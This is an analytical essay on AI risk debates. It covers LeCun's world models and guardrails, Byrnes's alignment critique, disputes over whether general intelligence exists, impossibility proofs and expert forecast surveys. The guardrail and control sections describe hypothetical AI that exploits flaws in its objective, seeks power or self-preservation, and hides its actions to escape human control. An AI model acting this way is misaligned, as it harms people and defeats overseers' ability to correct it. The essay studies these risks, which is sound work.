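Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026) describes a theorem by David Klindt, LeCun and Randall Balestriero about when a JEPA recovers the true variables behind what it observes, such as an object's position and speed. The guarantee requires those variables to follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and the training data to cover the possibilities evenly. The researchers tested this on a simulated arm with two joints. The embeddings accounted for about 95% of the variation in the joint angles when the data was evenly spread, but never more than half when the data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This is a serious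 restriction because a machine at work will mostly collect data while pursuing goals.

According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, LeCun and Balestriero made a more direct comparison in October, claiming that a small, well-trained model represents the world better than a language model 660 times its size. The planning results, however, all come from mazes, blocks and cups. They show that the method is improving, but they don't come close to what language models already do in mathematics and programming, and it is still uncertain whether world models will lead to human-level AI.

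### The company and its timetable

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 and founded AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris to develop world models. In March 2026 the company raised $1.03 billion from investors including Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos's investment office, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). It had no product or research result of its own at the time, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. Fortune (2026) traces many current world-model projects to a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, and names World Labs, which the Stanford professor Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, as another company in the field.

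LeCun has mostly given dates by which he does not expect human-level AI. At the VivaTech conference on 17 June 2026, he said his approach could produce systems that plan and reason, "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", but that "it's not going to happen next year", the Observer reported. In September he told students at Sciences Po that an intelligence superior to ours will probably emerge, though not within three years, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). He gave a more specific estimate in a session summarised in Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, saying he was optimistic that human-level AI could come within five to ten years, probably through a design other than today's language models.

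### Guardrails, and whether anybody can write them

LeCun thinks these machines would be safe as well as capable. In a slide for his Harvard lecture in March 2024, he promised machines that can reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe" (LeCun, 2024). He thinks this because people would write the machines' objective. The planner carries out the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so designers can add fixed costs, which he calls guardrails, for outcomes they want to prevent. If the quickest way to fetch a coffee involves knocking over a child, the guardrail gives that plan a high cost and the planner chooses a slower one.

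The 2022 paper already contained a version of this. Its "intrinsic cost" is a hard-wired module that training cannot change, and LeCun compares its output to pain, pleasure and hunger. Another module, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun has since said that submission to humans and empathy are essential guardrails. He would add many simple ones, such as not running people over, according to TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital*.

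Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works full time on how to give such machines good motives, thinks the plan leaves out the hard part. His *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) argues that nobody knows what code to put in the intrinsic cost module. Some of the drives LeCun suggested could work against human control. For example, a machine with a fixed drive to keep its battery charged has a reason to secure its own power supply if it predicts that people might not recharge it. Designers could leave out that drive, but Byrnes thinks curiosity may be necessary for learning. He also thinks even a useful goal, such as designing a better solar cell, gives a machine reasons to seek resources and avoid interference.

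Empathy is harder still, because no sensor measures it. Byrnes guesses at how somebody might build it:

- People watch video from the robot and rate each frame on questions such as whether nearby humans are experiencing joy.
- A network learns to predict their ratings.
- The designers freeze that network and put it in the intrinsic cost module.

A machine could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and giving them drugs until they praised it. Byrnes uses this example to argue that a planner searches for whatever scores best, so if the network gives a strange situation far too good a score, the search will tend to find it. He doesn't claim that this exact thing would happen. The critic can make similar mistakes about plans unlike anything in its training data. Freezing the module stops the machine from tampering with its objective, but also preserves any mistakes in that objective.

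A commenter replied that the cost module would read the world model's internal representation instead of raw video. Byrnes granted that this might make the network's mistakes less severe. But the representation changes as the world model learns, while the guardrail that reads it has to stay fixed. If the numbers that used to mean "a person is in the way" come to mean something else, the guardrail stops working. The theorem about recovering true variables matters here too, because a rule about a person's position can be no more reliable than the machine's estimate of that position.

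LeCun's own line of research offers some evidence that planners exploit errors. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) describes how the search in hierarchical JEPAs can drift toward unfamiliar states, where the world model is unreliable. A failure at a high level can then send every lower level toward the wrong goal. These are errors in predicting the world, not in the objective, and they make a robot fail its task. But the mechanism is the one Byrnes describes, and it already occurs in small systems.

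LeCun argues that safety will come from engineering. According to the Digital Watch summary, he says guardrails will make AI systems safe by construction, and he compares the problem to making aircraft safe through careful design and regulation. He also likens guardrails to the instincts that evolution hard-wired into animals and people. Byrnes accepts that human kindness shows such drives are possible, but points out that nobody knows how they work in the brain or whether they would develop in a machine that didn't grow up among people.

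LeCun's case is stronger for simple rules. Assran and colleagues limited each of their robot's movements to about 13 centimetres because the model was unreliable for larger ones, and no plan could break that limit. Designers can write such rules for any quantity they can measure. But a rule against running people over does not stop a machine from deceiving them, and the control premise depends on cases like deception. "Submission to humans" would cover deception if somebody could define it well enough for a planner to follow. The planners in *V-JEPA 2* and *H-JEPA* can't show whether this is possible because they minimise only the distance to a goal.

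Byrnes does acknowledge one advantage of LeCun's design. Engineers would know which part of the system models the world and which part judges outcomes, so they would know where to intervene. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes from the same month, proposes changes to the design, including an extra "altruism controller". It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but says the same of most other approaches. That is a reasonable defence of studying the design, but it falls well short of showing that the design is "safe by construction".

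### A different path to the same place

If LeCun is right about world models, they will lead to human-level AI even if language models don't. LeCun had said that only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei warns about. The journalist at Alliancy concluded that the world models LeCun wants to build therefore seem to be the ones to worry about.

LeCun's optimism about world models should also make someone who is unsure about language models expect human-level AI sooner. Suppose she gives language models a 20% chance of reaching human level within ten years, and then comes to believe that world models also have a 20% chance. If the two are independent, her total rises to 36%. The two designs can also be combined. Assran and colleagues connected their video encoder to a language model and achieved leading results for the combined model's size on several video question-answering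 tests.

The timetable supports LeCun against people who expect superintelligence within months. If nothing superior to humans arrives before September 2029, then Wang is wrong that the next twelve months will decide humanity's future. But five to ten years is not a long time, and LeCun has not estimated how long it would take to write guardrails that work. Byrnes worries that researchers will learn to build capable planners before they learn to write safe objectives, and so will know how to build dangerous machines but not safe ones. Even if LeCun is right about language models and the next three years, somebody would still need to work on those objectives now.

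## Arguments that general machine intelligence is impossible or ill-defined

LeCun wants to build human-level AI but doesn't think general intelligence exists, even in people. Other critics say no machine could be "smarter than humans" because the phrase has no definite meaning. A smaller group claims to have proved that nobody can build human-level AI, or at least not with machine learning. Either claim, if correct, would undermine the arrival and leap premises no matter which design researchers choose.

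### Intelligence as a mixture of abilities

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired, argued that intelligence is a mixture of many kinds of thinking rather than a single dimension, and that the mixture differs in each animal and machine. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of nuts, and a pocket calculator beats everyone at arithmetic, but neither is smarter than a person overall. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He expected future AI systems to be better than people in some ways and worse in others.

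The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker holds a similar view. In September 2026, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander challenged him to a public debate about the dangers of AI. Pinker declined and instead published his arguments in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (Pinker, 2026). He objected to treating intelligence as "a quantity of power" that one can extrapolate from animals to dull people, to smart people, and finally to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and not others, and depends on knowledge it can get only by observation and experiment.

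Kelly and Pinker are right that a mind can be good at one thing and bad at another, but this doesn't show that nothing could exceed human intelligence. Suppose one mind exceeds another only if it scores higher on every ability in a long list. Neither a squirrel nor a person exceeds the other, because each scores higher on some abilities. But a machine that scored higher than every person on every ability would exceed them all, without any need to combine the scores into a single number. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order, because it can leave some pairs unranked. The usual definition of superintelligence, which refers to "virtually all domains", has roughly this form.

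Kelly's claim must therefore be a prediction that no machine will ever surpass humans on nearly the whole list. That could be true, but the squirrel and the calculator are weak evidence for it, because squirrels didn't evolve to be good at everything and calculators weren't designed to be.

### LeCun against Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, although human intelligence is highly specialised and only feels general. For example, he said humans are bad at chess because the brain has too little memory to search through many possible moves. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence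 "complete BS"*.

Universal intelligence is the ability to act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis used "general" in a weaker sense, to describe a system whose design could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He thinks brains and today's large AI models both come close to this. He conceded that any real, finite system has to specialise to some degree, but he found it amazing that brains which evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone science and the 747.

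LeCun and three co-authors answered him two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say they are not confusing the two ideas, because people have neither kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could compute anything in principle, its limited memory, time and attention let it handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. People feel general because they can't see the problems they can't solve.

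LeCun and Hassabis disagree mostly about what "general" means. Both accept that people can learn medicine, plumbing or chess, and that nobody could learn every possible task. Existential risk depends on how machines compare with people, and LeCun's view is not reassuring about that. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest human chess player ever, is good only by human standards, and that it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays much better. If human abilities are this far from the limit in other fields too, machines could far exceed them there as well.

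Goldfeder and colleagues also reject existing definitions of AGI. One defines it as a machine that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They call this inconsistent because, they argue, human thinking is not general. But this objection applies only to the word "general", and somebody could still build the machine described. They reply that wording matters a lot when it sets the goal of a whole field. That is fair advice for researchers, who might otherwise aim only to imitate people, but it doesn't make the machine any less likely.

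They propose a more ambitious goal than human-level AI, which they call "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks. In May 2026, LeCun made the related argument that real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training (The Decoder, *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*). LeCun rejects the concept of general intelligence, but his replacement still allows machines to be compared with people, who also differ from machines in how quickly they learn, and a machine could come to exceed them on this measure.

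The one substantive prediction Goldfeder and colleagues make is that specialised systems will beat general ones built with the same resources. Their best example is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed specifically to predict the shapes of proteins. They also point out that training a network on several tasks can make it worse at each one if the tasks compete for its capacity. They argue for using different AI systems to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

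But a superintelligence would only have to beat people. A general system could lose every game to the best chess program and still beat Magnus Carlsen. The paper also suggests combining specialists into larger systems, and notes that some language models already send each query to specialised parts of the network. A large enough collection of coordinated specialists would have the broad abilities that make people worry about a single general mind.

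### Whether a machine's abilities improve together

Alexander replied to Pinker on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He said his argument needs no special theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and at some point the models will pass people. He accepts that progress will level off eventually, but sees no good reason to expect this to happen just below human level. (He also holds Pinker's earlier predictions about language models against him.)

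He then argues that intelligence behaves more like a single quantity than Pinker allows. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*, for general factor. Alexander says researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. AI models also tend to improve at many tasks together, and the models that are best at translation are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without specific training. This is some evidence against Goldfeder and colleagues' view that tasks compete for a network's capacity.

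His main statistical evidence comes from *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They collected dozens of language models' scores on standard tests and looked for a few underlying factors that would account for the differences between models. A single factor explained about 80% of the variance. Alexander describes this as 80% of the variance on "any benchmark", but the figure is for the tests taken together, so the factor can explain more of the variance on some tests than on others.

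Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto's finding is good evidence that language models can be ranked, at least roughly, on one scale, but much weaker evidence about how they compare with people. If each new model gains ten points on a mathematics test and ten on a driving test, one factor explains all the differences between models, even if they are all far better than people at mathematics and far worse at driving. Models also resemble each other in design and training data, so a better one will often be better at nearly everything, whereas a person and a language model have much less in common. Pinker could therefore accept that GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 across the board and still doubt that any GPT will surpass people in the same way.

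Alexander answers that uneven progress is temporary, because a model that keeps improving should eventually pass people even at the things it is relatively bad at. That could take a long time, though. Suppose people score 100 on two tests. A model scores 90 on one and gains ten points a year, and scores 10 on the other and gains one point a year. It matches people on the first test after one year and on the second after 90 years. Superintelligence can arrive soon only if the slowest important ability also improves quickly, and a high average rate of progress doesn't guarantee that.

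Both sides can also find evidence in a model whose abilities are uneven. *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* describes emails from 2022 in which Pinker was more impressed by GPT-3's blunders, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson by its abilities.

Hanania, a commentator who discussed the subject with Pinker by email, suggested that arguments about *g* had primed people to place humans, animals and machines on a single scale of intelligence. Even if this explains why people believe in such a scale, it does not show that they are wrong.

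### The parody about size

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues parodied such arguments in *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, published on April Fools' Day 2017. They claimed to prove that no machine could ever be larger than a human, though they conceded in a footnote that lamp posts exceed people "in narrow dimensions". One of their seven arguments is that "human-level largeness" is meaningless, since it might refer to height, weight, volume or "the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height". Another is that humans are already universally large, because they can always stand on a chair or put on a thick sweater.

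Alexander uses the parody against Pinker. Whether a short, fat person is bigger than a tall, thin one depends on what "bigger" means, but a cruise ship is bigger than either. He thinks "intelligent", like most words, is vague in borderline cases but clear in extreme ones.

That is a good answer to Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't show that anybody can build a mind that exceeds ours as a cruise ship exceeds a person. A ship exceeds a person in height, weight and volume partly because geometry connects these measures. Doubling an object's height while keeping its shape and material makes it eight times as heavy. No such law connects skill at mathematics with skill at calming a frightened child.

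Vehicles would be a fairer comparison for Kelly's view. Nobody has built one that beats all others at crossing oceans, climbing stairs and landing on a roof, and making a cruise ship larger doesn't help it climb stairs. But minds may differ from vehicles too, because learning one subject often helps with another. Researchers have to test machines to find out how far that help extends, rather than rely on either analogy.

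The parody also targets only claims of impossibility. In a final footnote, Garfinkel and colleagues joke about why they didn't argue for "the much weaker claim" that supersized machines are unlikely soon. They say many of the academics who worry about such machines already accept that claim and think distant or unlikely events are worth preparing for anyway. Ng and LeCun mostly make this weaker kind of claim, so the parody doesn't apply to most of what they say.

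### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on the no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search and optimisation in 1997. According to the version for learning, if every possible rule is equally likely, all learners have the same expected accuracy on inputs they haven't seen.

There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible rules for labeling three inputs yes or no. A learner sees the labels of the first two inputs and has to guess the third. The table compares a learner that repeats the second label (Repeat) with one that guesses its opposite (Switch).

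| Labels of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Repeat | Switch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| yes, yes, no | wrong | right |
| yes, no, yes | wrong | right |
| yes, no, no | right | wrong |
| no, yes, yes | right | wrong |
| no, yes, no | wrong | right |
| no, no, yes | wrong | right |
| no, no, no | right | wrong |

Each learner is right under four of the eight rules. No method could do better. Whatever the first two labels are, exactly two rules fit them, and these rules disagree about the third, so any guess is right under one rule and wrong under the other.

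Now suppose the inputs are temperatures of 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the label is whether a certain chocolate melts. Chocolate that melts at one temperature also melts at any higher one, so only four rules remain: it melts at all three temperatures, at 20 and 30, at 30 only, or at none. Repeat is right under three of these rules and Switch under one. The theorem no longer applies because the rules are no longer equally likely.

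The real world has a lot of structure like this. Nearby points in a photograph tend to have similar colours, and objects don't vanish when nobody is looking. A learner whose assumptions fit such regularities can do well on a huge range of real problems, though it will do badly in imaginary worlds where the regularities fail.

The theorem also applies to brains. Averaged over all possible rules, a person guesses no better than Switch does, yet people have built cities and cured diseases. So the theorem can't limit machines to human level. Goldfeder and colleagues use it more narrowly, against definitions of AGI that require success at anything computable. They are right about those definitions, and Hassabis had already conceded the practical point. But human-level AI only has to be good at the tasks people are good at, which are a tiny and highly structured part of all possible tasks.

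### A proof that learning is intractable

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to prove that nobody could use machine learning to produce human-level AI in a realistic amount of time, even with perfect data and unlimited money. They accept that such AI is possible in principle, since human thinking might be a form of computation.

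A method is tractable, in their sense, if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. For a problem of size 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Human behaviour is a distribution of situations paired with responses, and an engineer can sample from it freely.
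2. The engineer has to find a program, below some maximum length, that gives a human-like response to new situations noticeably more often than random guessing would.
3. Suppose that a tractable method could always find such a program when one exists.
4. The engineer could then use it to solve a different problem, which is to tell whether some short program fits a set of data perfectly or no short program does better than chance. She would run the method and test its answer on fresh data.
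5. Computer scientists have shown that this other problem is NP-hard, and most of them believe that no tractable method can solve such problems.
6. So the method in step 3 almost certainly doesn't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI systems people make in the next few decades will be at best "decoys", which look like human thinking without capturing it.

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, identified the main problem in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). Step 4 holds only if the method in step 3 works for every distribution, including those that make the other problem hard. But an engineer who wants human-like AI needs only a method that works for human behaviour, which is one particular kind of distribution. Van Rooij and colleagues do not prove that human behaviour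 is among the hard cases.

The proof uses no specific facts about people. If "human-like responses" were replaced with "correct labels for photographs of cats and dogs", every step would still hold. The proof would then imply that no machine can learn to tell cats from dogs, which machines learned to do years ago. The standard in step 2 is also not very demanding, and language models already predict what people write far better than chance.

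Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. Anyone attempting it would have to define "human-like" precisely enough to show that human behaviour is hard to learn. They would also have to account for the assumptions built into particular learning systems because, as in the chocolate example, a system whose assumptions suit the data may easily solve a problem that is hard in general. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same point about planning, which is intractable in the worst case but often manageable for an agent that can exploit the structure of its surroundings.

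### Brains as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, reject human-level AI even in principle. Neither LeCun nor Domingos goes that far. The argument of their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) can be reduced to three premises:

- Human intelligence is the work of a complex system, made up of the brain and body in their surroundings.
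- Nobody can write a mathematical model that predicts such a system adequately.
- A computer can do only what a mathematical model tells it to do.

They conclude that no computer can match human intelligence. A complex system, as they use the term, has many parts that change how they interact. Energy constantly flows through it, and small differences can have large effects. It also keeps entering new states, so a record of its past is not a fair sample of its future. They intend this last property to answer the objection that engineers no longer write models by hand but let a network learn from data.

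The second premise is plausible, at least for exact prediction over long periods. But a machine can match an ability without predicting the system that has it. A chess program can beat Carlsen even though it can't reliably predict his next move. Similarly, no computer can forecast the weather on a given day six months from now, but weather models can generate realistic weather for that day. To be as capable as a person, a machine has to produce responses that are as good as the person's, but not necessarily the same.

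Landgrebe and Smith could answer that chess has fixed rules, while conversation and social life don't. They accept that machines can excel in closed settings. But their 2019 paper *There Is No General AI: Why Turing Machines Cannot Pass the Turing Test* also applies their argument to conversation. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test in 2025 with five-minute conversations, and judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. A longer or more expert examination would be harder to pass, but open conversation has still proved much less of a barrier than their argument implied.

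Landgrebe and Smith's point that the past is not a fair sample of the future is more serious, and it fits LeCun's complaint that language models struggle with unfamiliar situations. But people also have to learn from the past. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that brains can cope with new situations in some way that no computer could, which the complexity of brains doesn't prove.

### How much generality a danger needs

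Asked how AI might kill everyone, Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, mentioned creating a new virus or hacking critical infrastructure. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* (2026) calls such events "crisis risks", which could kill people but would not end civilisation. According to IT之家's summary of his letter, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously but rejects talk of extinction.

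None of these dangers requires a machine that is good at everything. A system that could design viruses but couldn't hold a conversation would still be dangerous if somebody wanted to use it, because that person would supply the aim, the planning and the laboratory work. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves write that AI doesn't have to be general to be powerful. Whether such a system could cause extinction, rather than a terrible epidemic, depends on biology and on how well people respond, so arguments about the nature of intelligence can't settle it.

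The control premise is more demanding, since it concerns a machine that pursues its own course and that people can't stop. Such a machine would have to do its own planning, and it would probably also need to hide what it was doing, break into computers, and persuade or pay people to do physical work for it. To outlast humanity, it would have to keep power stations and chip factories running without any help, and LeCun's doubts about robots would matter most here. But people could permanently lose control of the future even if they survived to run the power stations. To bring that about, a machine would need to be much better than people at perhaps four or five things, and it could still be worse than some animals at others.

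## Expert forecasts and the record of past predictions

If human-level AI is possible, the arrival premise depends on how soon someone might build it. Critics who think human-level AI is far off often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), 76% of the 475 researchers in the survey thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

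Other surveys asked for dates. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences since 2016. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the fourth round, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives many of the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives forecasts from a standing panel of AI experts and from superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in October 2026, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives results from the poll.

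| Survey | Who answered | Question | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAAI, published March 2025 | 475 researchers, two-thirds of them academics | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% think it unlikely or very unlikely |
| AI Impacts, December 2024, published September 2026 | 1,580 authors from six leading conferences and journals | When will machines do every task better and more cheaply than people? | Even chance by 2042 |
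| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Panel of AI experts | Will most of the panel agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when? | 80% chance; median year 2050 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | About 1,900 users | When will somebody announce the first general AI system? | October 2032 |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 researchers | When will AGI arrive? | 22% think it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |

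The forecasts range from "already" to the middle of the century, partly because the respondents were predicting different things. Metaculus requires its general AI system to assemble a complicated model car. The Forecasting Research Institute leaves out physical work but requires the AI to beat a 90th-percentile professional in every other occupation.

### Whether a missing breakthrough means a long wait

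The AAAI survey did not ask when AGI would arrive, and someone who doubts that scaling will produce it may still expect another design to do so soon. It is also unclear how many people the 76% represents, because the survey covered many topics and participants chose which to answer. Only 31% of them answered the questions about embodied AI, meaning robots and other AI with a body (AAAI 2025).

"Current approaches" meant those of early 2025, and it is hard to say what would count as merely scaling them up. The "thinking" models that could keep a running total for two thousand steps gained that ability through reinforcement learning as well as size. The 76% could be right about scaling even if developers reach AGI by gradually changing today's models.

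Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, doubts that scaling will lead to AGI but still worries about the risks. In Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he says that he has "never bought into the scaling argument", and he thinks the investment bubble will burst without major breakthroughs. But he also says that if anybody wins the race to AGI, "everyone loses because we don't know how to control systems" more intelligent than people. He had already called the vast investments in scaling "misplaced" when AAAI published its survey, according to TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone*. Russell also co-chaired the AAAI report's chapter on ethics and safety, which critics who quote the 76% rarely mention. The chapter sets out the argument that machines more capable than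 people would very likely pursue objectives people did not intend.

Russell worries before the breakthroughs arrive because nobody can predict when they will. His essay *Of Myths and Moonshine* takes its title from the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in September 1933 dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. However, physicists have also spent some seventy years looking for a practical way to get power from nuclear fusion. Together, the examples suggest that a technology "several breakthroughs away" could arrive at almost any time.

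The Cybernews poll suggests that many researchers see it this way. About 66% of respondents thought that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 52% thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough. These figures add up to 118%, so at least 18% held both views. The poll had only 103 respondents, so the exact share is unreliable.

### Forecast dates that keep moving

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers four times about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 they gave an even chance of this happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024.

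The 2042 forecast, for when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, is very sensitive to wording. When AI Impacts asked about the full automation of every occupation instead, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, so the two forecasts are inconsistent. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found a similar gap a year earlier, with 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. It makes either date hard to trust, but both dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2024, and that shift is better evidence that researchers had become less sceptical.

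The repeated shift toward earlier dates is a small reason to expect human-level AI sooner than the most recent forecast. A forecaster who uses evidence well should move her date later about as often as earlier. If she keeps moving it earlier, she may be reacting too slowly to new evidence. But the respondents changed from survey to survey, and the biggest shift followed the release of ChatGPT, so the revisions could also reflect a single surprise that forecasters took time to absorb.

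In the Forecasting Research Institute's figures, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this would happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Multiplying these by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate questions.

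Sceptics can fairly cite these figures against somebody who expects superintelligence within a year. But the figures don't support rejecting the arrival premise, because a one-in-five chance within 13 years is too large to ignore. The institute's criteria are also strict. A machine would not qualify, however dangerous it was, if it failed in one occupation or cost more than five times as much as human labour.

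The experts were also predicting their own panel's agreement, which could come years after the machine itself. The two are easy to confuse. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute had to correct an earlier report after a mistake about such a question.

All these results depend on who answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's prospects. But AI Impacts thinks its survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences from which it drew its sample. This matters because company and academic researchers disagree. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*,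 interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth in AI's abilities. People inside the companies see new systems first, but they also have money and reputation invested in them, so it isn't obvious which group's judgement is more reliable.

### What divides the experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind these disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, mostly from academics. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

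| Statement | Share who agreed |
| --- | --- |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| People generally overstate the catastrophic risks of AI | 43% |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% |
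| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |

The shares for "too far away" and "should be concerned" add up to 119%, so at least 19% of respondents apparently agreed with both. The two views can be consistent, because a researcher could think AGI is far away and still worry that a system well short of it might help somebody make a virus.

Field found that respondents who expected AIs to be tools also tended to think that people could switch them off and that others overstated the risks. Those who expected self-preservation to emerge tended to think researchers should worry. The belief that existing methods can produce AGI was not among the most closely linked beliefs, although safety researchers agreed with it more than academics did. Field's results suggest that experts' level of worry depends more on whether they think people could control AGI than on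 whether they think existing methods can produce it, even though LeCun and his opponents spend much of their time arguing about language models.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different final goals favour the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Field concluded that better explanations would help. They might, but people also tend not to read about dangers they find implausible. The comparison between groups is fragile because it includes only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

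The median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. The mean was about 18%. Only a tenth of the people contacted replied, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such events. In a different survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, 3% named existential risk as their main concern. The two results don't conflict, because a person can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

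### How earlier predictions turned out

Brookings quotes LeCun as saying in 2024 that the history of AI is an "obsession of people being overly optimistic". Plenty of evidence supports this, but sceptics have made bad predictions too.

One of the best-known predictions about language models is LeCun's. In January 2022 he told Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this from text. Pinker's doubts about language models appear in Alexander's reply to him, so an opponent chose the examples. Those of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, come from R&D World. On the other side of the debate, *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI agents speeding up AI research until their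 abilities far exceed people's.

| Side | Who and when | Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sceptical | Pinker, 2019–2023 | Larger models would not overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two | Wrong |
| Sceptical | LeCun, January 2022 | No model would learn from text that an object moves with the table under it | Wrong: GPT-4 could answer such questions a year later |
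| Sceptical | Marcus, 2022 | Scaling would not solve the core problems of language models | Disputed |
| Sceptical | Brookings, July 2025 | There was "plenty of time", since agents were not close to doing AI research | Doubtful: OpenAI and Anthropic now report, on their own measures, that agents do part of it |
| Bullish | Vernor Vinge, 1993 | People would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years | Wrong |
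| Bullish | Hinton, 2016 | AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the date; hospitals still train radiologists |
| Bullish | Musk, 2019 | Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong: it began a small service in one city in 2025 |
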